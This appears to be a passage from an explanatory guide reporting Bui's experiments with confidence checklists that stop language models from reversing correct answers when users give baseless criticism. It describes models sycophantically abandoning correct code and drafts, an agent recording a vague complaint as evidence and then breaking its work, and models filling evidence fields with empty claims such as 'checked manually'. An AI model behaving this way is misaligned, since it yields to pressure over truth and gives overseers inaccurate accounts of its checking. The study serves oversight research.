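Bui tested three schedules. With Always-On Betting, the model writes a checklist before every message from the user. With On-Demand Betting, it first gives a quick overall confidence figure and writes the checklist only if that figure is below 90%. With Draft-First Betting, which is for work without a user, the model finishes a draft, lists the claims the draft depends on and rechecks the least certain ones before submitting.

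In one coding example, a model wrote code that passed all 153 hidden tests. A simulated user then said that part of it "doesn't seem right" and told the model to redo it. Without a checklist, the model apologised, rewrote the code and broke three tests. When the model had already used a checklist to record 95% confidence in the relevant claim and cite a test that the code had passed, it kept the code and asked which case needed changing.

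### False reversals before and after

The largest effect came in reviews of patches, which are sets of changes to a program's code. Five of Google's Gemini models judged whether each patch met a list of requirements, then received a complaint that named no fault. Their confidence fell by about the same amount whether or not the requirement was met, so a reviewer could not use the drop to tell which requirements to doubt. The models reversed 744 of 6,074 correct judgements (12.2%) without Always-On Betting and 1 of 6,130 (0.02%) with it.

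Bui used finished reports and calculations to test whether it mattered when a model's confidence was recorded. Each of the five models handled 20 drafts that a user criticised. The criticism was justified for only 5 of them, and the other 15 were correct.

| Method | Correct drafts spoiled | Flawed drafts fixed |
|---|---|---|
| No record | 54.7% (41 of 75) | 96% (24 of 25) |
| Record written after the criticism | 45.3% (34 of 75) | 96% (24 of 25) |
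| Record written before the criticism | 12.0% (9 of 75) | 92% (23 of 25) |

Both versions of the record used the same prompt and the same rule, so the difference comes from timing. Bui's explanation is that after reading the objection, a model writes a weaker record that agrees with the critic. The fall from 96% to 92% is a single draft, too little to show whether early records make models miss valid criticism. The strongest model, Gemini 4.0 Argon, did not benefit. It spoiled none of its correct drafts without a record and one with a record.

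Forensic guidance is less strict about timing. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025), a summary from an American centre for forensic statistics, describes the expanded unmasking method as still effective at any point in an examiner's work. That may be true for people, but the method probably offers little protection when an analyst asks a model for its "original" confidence after criticising its answer.

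### What the record adds to the rule

According to Bui, a model needed both the record and the rule. With only the rule, it had to judge its work from scratch after reading the complaint, and with only the record, it still treated the complaint as an order to change its answer.

The detailed results suggest that an instruction alone can prevent most of the damage, and that adding the record helps further. In a separate run of the report test, four smaller Gemini models spoiled 35 of 60 correct drafts with neither the instruction nor the record. They spoiled 4 when simply told to stand firm unless the user gave new evidence, and none with the full method. On one set of patches, the average rates of false reversal under the same three conditions were 15.9%, 4.4% and 1.0%.

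An instruction to stand firm can also make a model ignore valid criticism. Bui tested this with 476 exam questions, half with a misleading hint and half with a hint that pointed out a real mistake. As the prompts became more insistent, models resisted more misleading hints but also rejected more valid ones. For all four models tested, the full method had the highest or joint highest success rate when averaged across the two kinds of hint. It beat the simple instruction by 0.2 to 3 points.

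A human reviewer also needs the record to see the model's answer and confidence from before she gave her opinion. A rule may stop the model from changing its answer to agree with her, but it doesn't give her that information.

### Confidence in each claim

Models submitted patches for up to 110 coding tasks. A simulated reviewer then challenged one requirement in each patch, and a hidden test showed whether the complaint was right. The models' confidence in the challenged requirement was much more accurate, by Brier score, than their confidence in the whole patch. One missed case makes an entire patch fail. If a patch has ten independent requirements, each with a 95% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all ten is only about 60%.

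Keeping claims separate also limits how many of them an objection affects. If the analyst points out that the server's clock runs an hour fast, the model should revisit the download at 23:52, but the clock error is no reason to change its assessment of whether the other accounts copied the file.

Listing claims doesn't make a model's confidence trustworthy. On 500 very hard exam questions, Draft-First Betting raised the accuracy of four models by 1 to 5 points and improved all their Brier scores. Part of the improvement in Brier scores probably came from the prompt, which told the models to multiply their confidence in the separate claims and to state no more than 80% if any claim was unverified. Both instructions lower an overconfident model's stated confidence. Even then, the scores were between 0.344 and 0.488, worse than the 0.25 a model would get by always saying 50%.

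### Early records of bad work

Recording a model's answer before it is criticized can preserve a mistake as well as a correct answer. In a test on financial questions, the smaller models often began with a wrong calculation, and more than 70% of the user's replies contained a useful correction. With Always-On Betting, Gemini 3.8 Flash's pass rate fell from 74% to 42%. Gemini 4.0 Argon's first calculations were better, and its pass rate fell only from 86% to 84%.

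Bui found similar problems with unfinished code. In 80 coding sessions for each method, users sent both mistaken complaints and real bug reports before the work was finished. Models completed 35 tasks with no checklist, 29 with On-Demand Betting and 22 with Always-On Betting. On-Demand Betting raised the share of reported bugs that Gemini 3.8 Flash fixed from 52% to 74%, but lowered the share across all four models from 56% to 46%.

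Recording confidence worked better once a model had finished and tested its code. False reversals then fell for all four models, and final pass rates rose for three. However, Gemini 3.8 Flash made no change after 10 of 25 valid bug reports when it had a record of claims and probabilities, compared with 4 of 24 without one.

Models performed worse under a strict confidence threshold. When Bui made them keep every claim they had rated at 75% or higher, whatever the user said, the models did no better than if they had ignored all criticism. The analyst should therefore record the model's first confidence report after it has read all the logs, and use that report to judge later changes, not to forbid them.

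All these results come from one company's models and from simulated users, whose mistaken criticism was usually a short objection with no details. Bui chose the thresholds by hand. Of the 85 main comparisons, 25 remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The experiments are good evidence that early records can protect a model's correct work from mistaken criticism. But they didn't test whether those records help people decide when to trust a model, because users never saw the private checklist and Bui didn't measure any human reviewer's decisions. In Smalarz's experiment, showing evaluators a witness's early statements didn't help them.

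### What recording costs

In the coding sessions with mixed feedback, Always-On Betting produced about 17,500 extra checklist tokens per session, while On-Demand Betting produced about 2,700, or 85% fewer.

That saving would be a poor fit for human oversight because On-Demand Betting skips the checklist when the model is at least 90% confident. Reviewers are most likely to act on those answers, so mistakes in them can do the most harm. It would be safer to save the answer and overall confidence every time, which adds very little overhead, and to request the full checklist of claims whenever someone could lose a job or face an accusation.

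The analyst's time probably costs more than the tokens. If she needs half an hour to read the logs and form her own view, 40 leaks would take 20 hours. She could limit this to cases where the company might act against someone, plus a few others chosen at random. Without the random cases, she wouldn't learn how often the model wrongly clears an account.

### Agents that work over many turns

An AI agent may investigate a leak for hours, searching mail servers and reading door records while the analyst sends it messages. There is then no single moment when it gives its answer, and the analyst's comments may influence which records it opens next. To address this, Bui's software had the model write its checklist before showing it the user's next message. A company's software could hold back the analyst's messages in the same way.

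The software should ask the model to record its confidence rather than rely on the model to do so unprompted. On long tasks where Bui let the agents decide whether to write a checklist, Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote one 82% of the time, Gemini 4.0 Argon did so 13.5% of the time, and Gemini 3.8 Flash never did.

When a model makes repeated records, one can also distort another. In one coding session, an agent had met all six of its goals and passed a test when the user made a vague complaint. The agent kept its work, but in its next checklist it wrote that the code needed revision and cited the complaint as evidence. After another complaint, it rewrote the code, which then no longer met five of the six goals.

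To prevent this, each piece of evidence in the log needs a named source, such as a file, a test or a person's message. The analyst's remark that account 4 "fits what she had heard" should never appear as support for a claim about the logs. The software should also add new records without overwriting old ones, so that a reviewer can see when a complaint began to be treated as fact.

### When recording becomes form-filling

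Bui found that models without tools for checking their answers often filled the evidence field with phrases such as "checked manually". These notes slightly lowered accuracy compared with recording only claims and probabilities. People can also fill in forms with empty answers. An analyst in a hurry might read the model's report first and copy its answer into the space for her independent view, or log the cause of every change as "further analysis".

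To look for signs of this, the company can check whether the cited log lines exist and whether confidence varies from case to case. If the analyst always submits her own view seconds after opening the logs, she probably hasn't read them. The company could also include a few staged cases in which the model's report is wrong and see whether she notices.

Incentives can also distort reported confidence. The economist Roger Koppl modelled forensic examiners who choose a confidence label partly by considering whether later information might reverse their conclusion. In reply, Biedermann and Gittelson, in *Commentary on “Strategic choice in linear sequential unmasking”*, argue that laboratories should score stated probabilities against the truth, for example with the Brier score. Lower Brier scores are better, and an examiner gets the best expected score by stating the probability she believes.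 If she thinks a conclusion has a 65% chance of being right, she expects a score of 0.23 if she says 65% and 0.32 if she says 95%.

It can be hard to establish who leaked the file. If the company decides that account 4 was guilty because the model said so, it will score the model's answer as correct even if the owner is innocent. To score the answer properly, the company needs evidence that doesn't depend on the model, such as a corroborated confession or a copy of the file on the leaker's computer. Cases with such evidence may be easier than the rest, which would make the model look more accurate than it is.

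Managers can discourage honest logs if they treat every change as an error. Biedermann and Gittelson quote the statistician Bruno de Finetti, who compared successive probabilities to a watch that is right when it shows 6:05 and still right four hours later when it shows 10:05. Likewise, 65% was reasonable before the login record arrived, and 85% was reasonable afterwards. If the analyst expects to be blamed for the change, she may leave the first figure out of her report.
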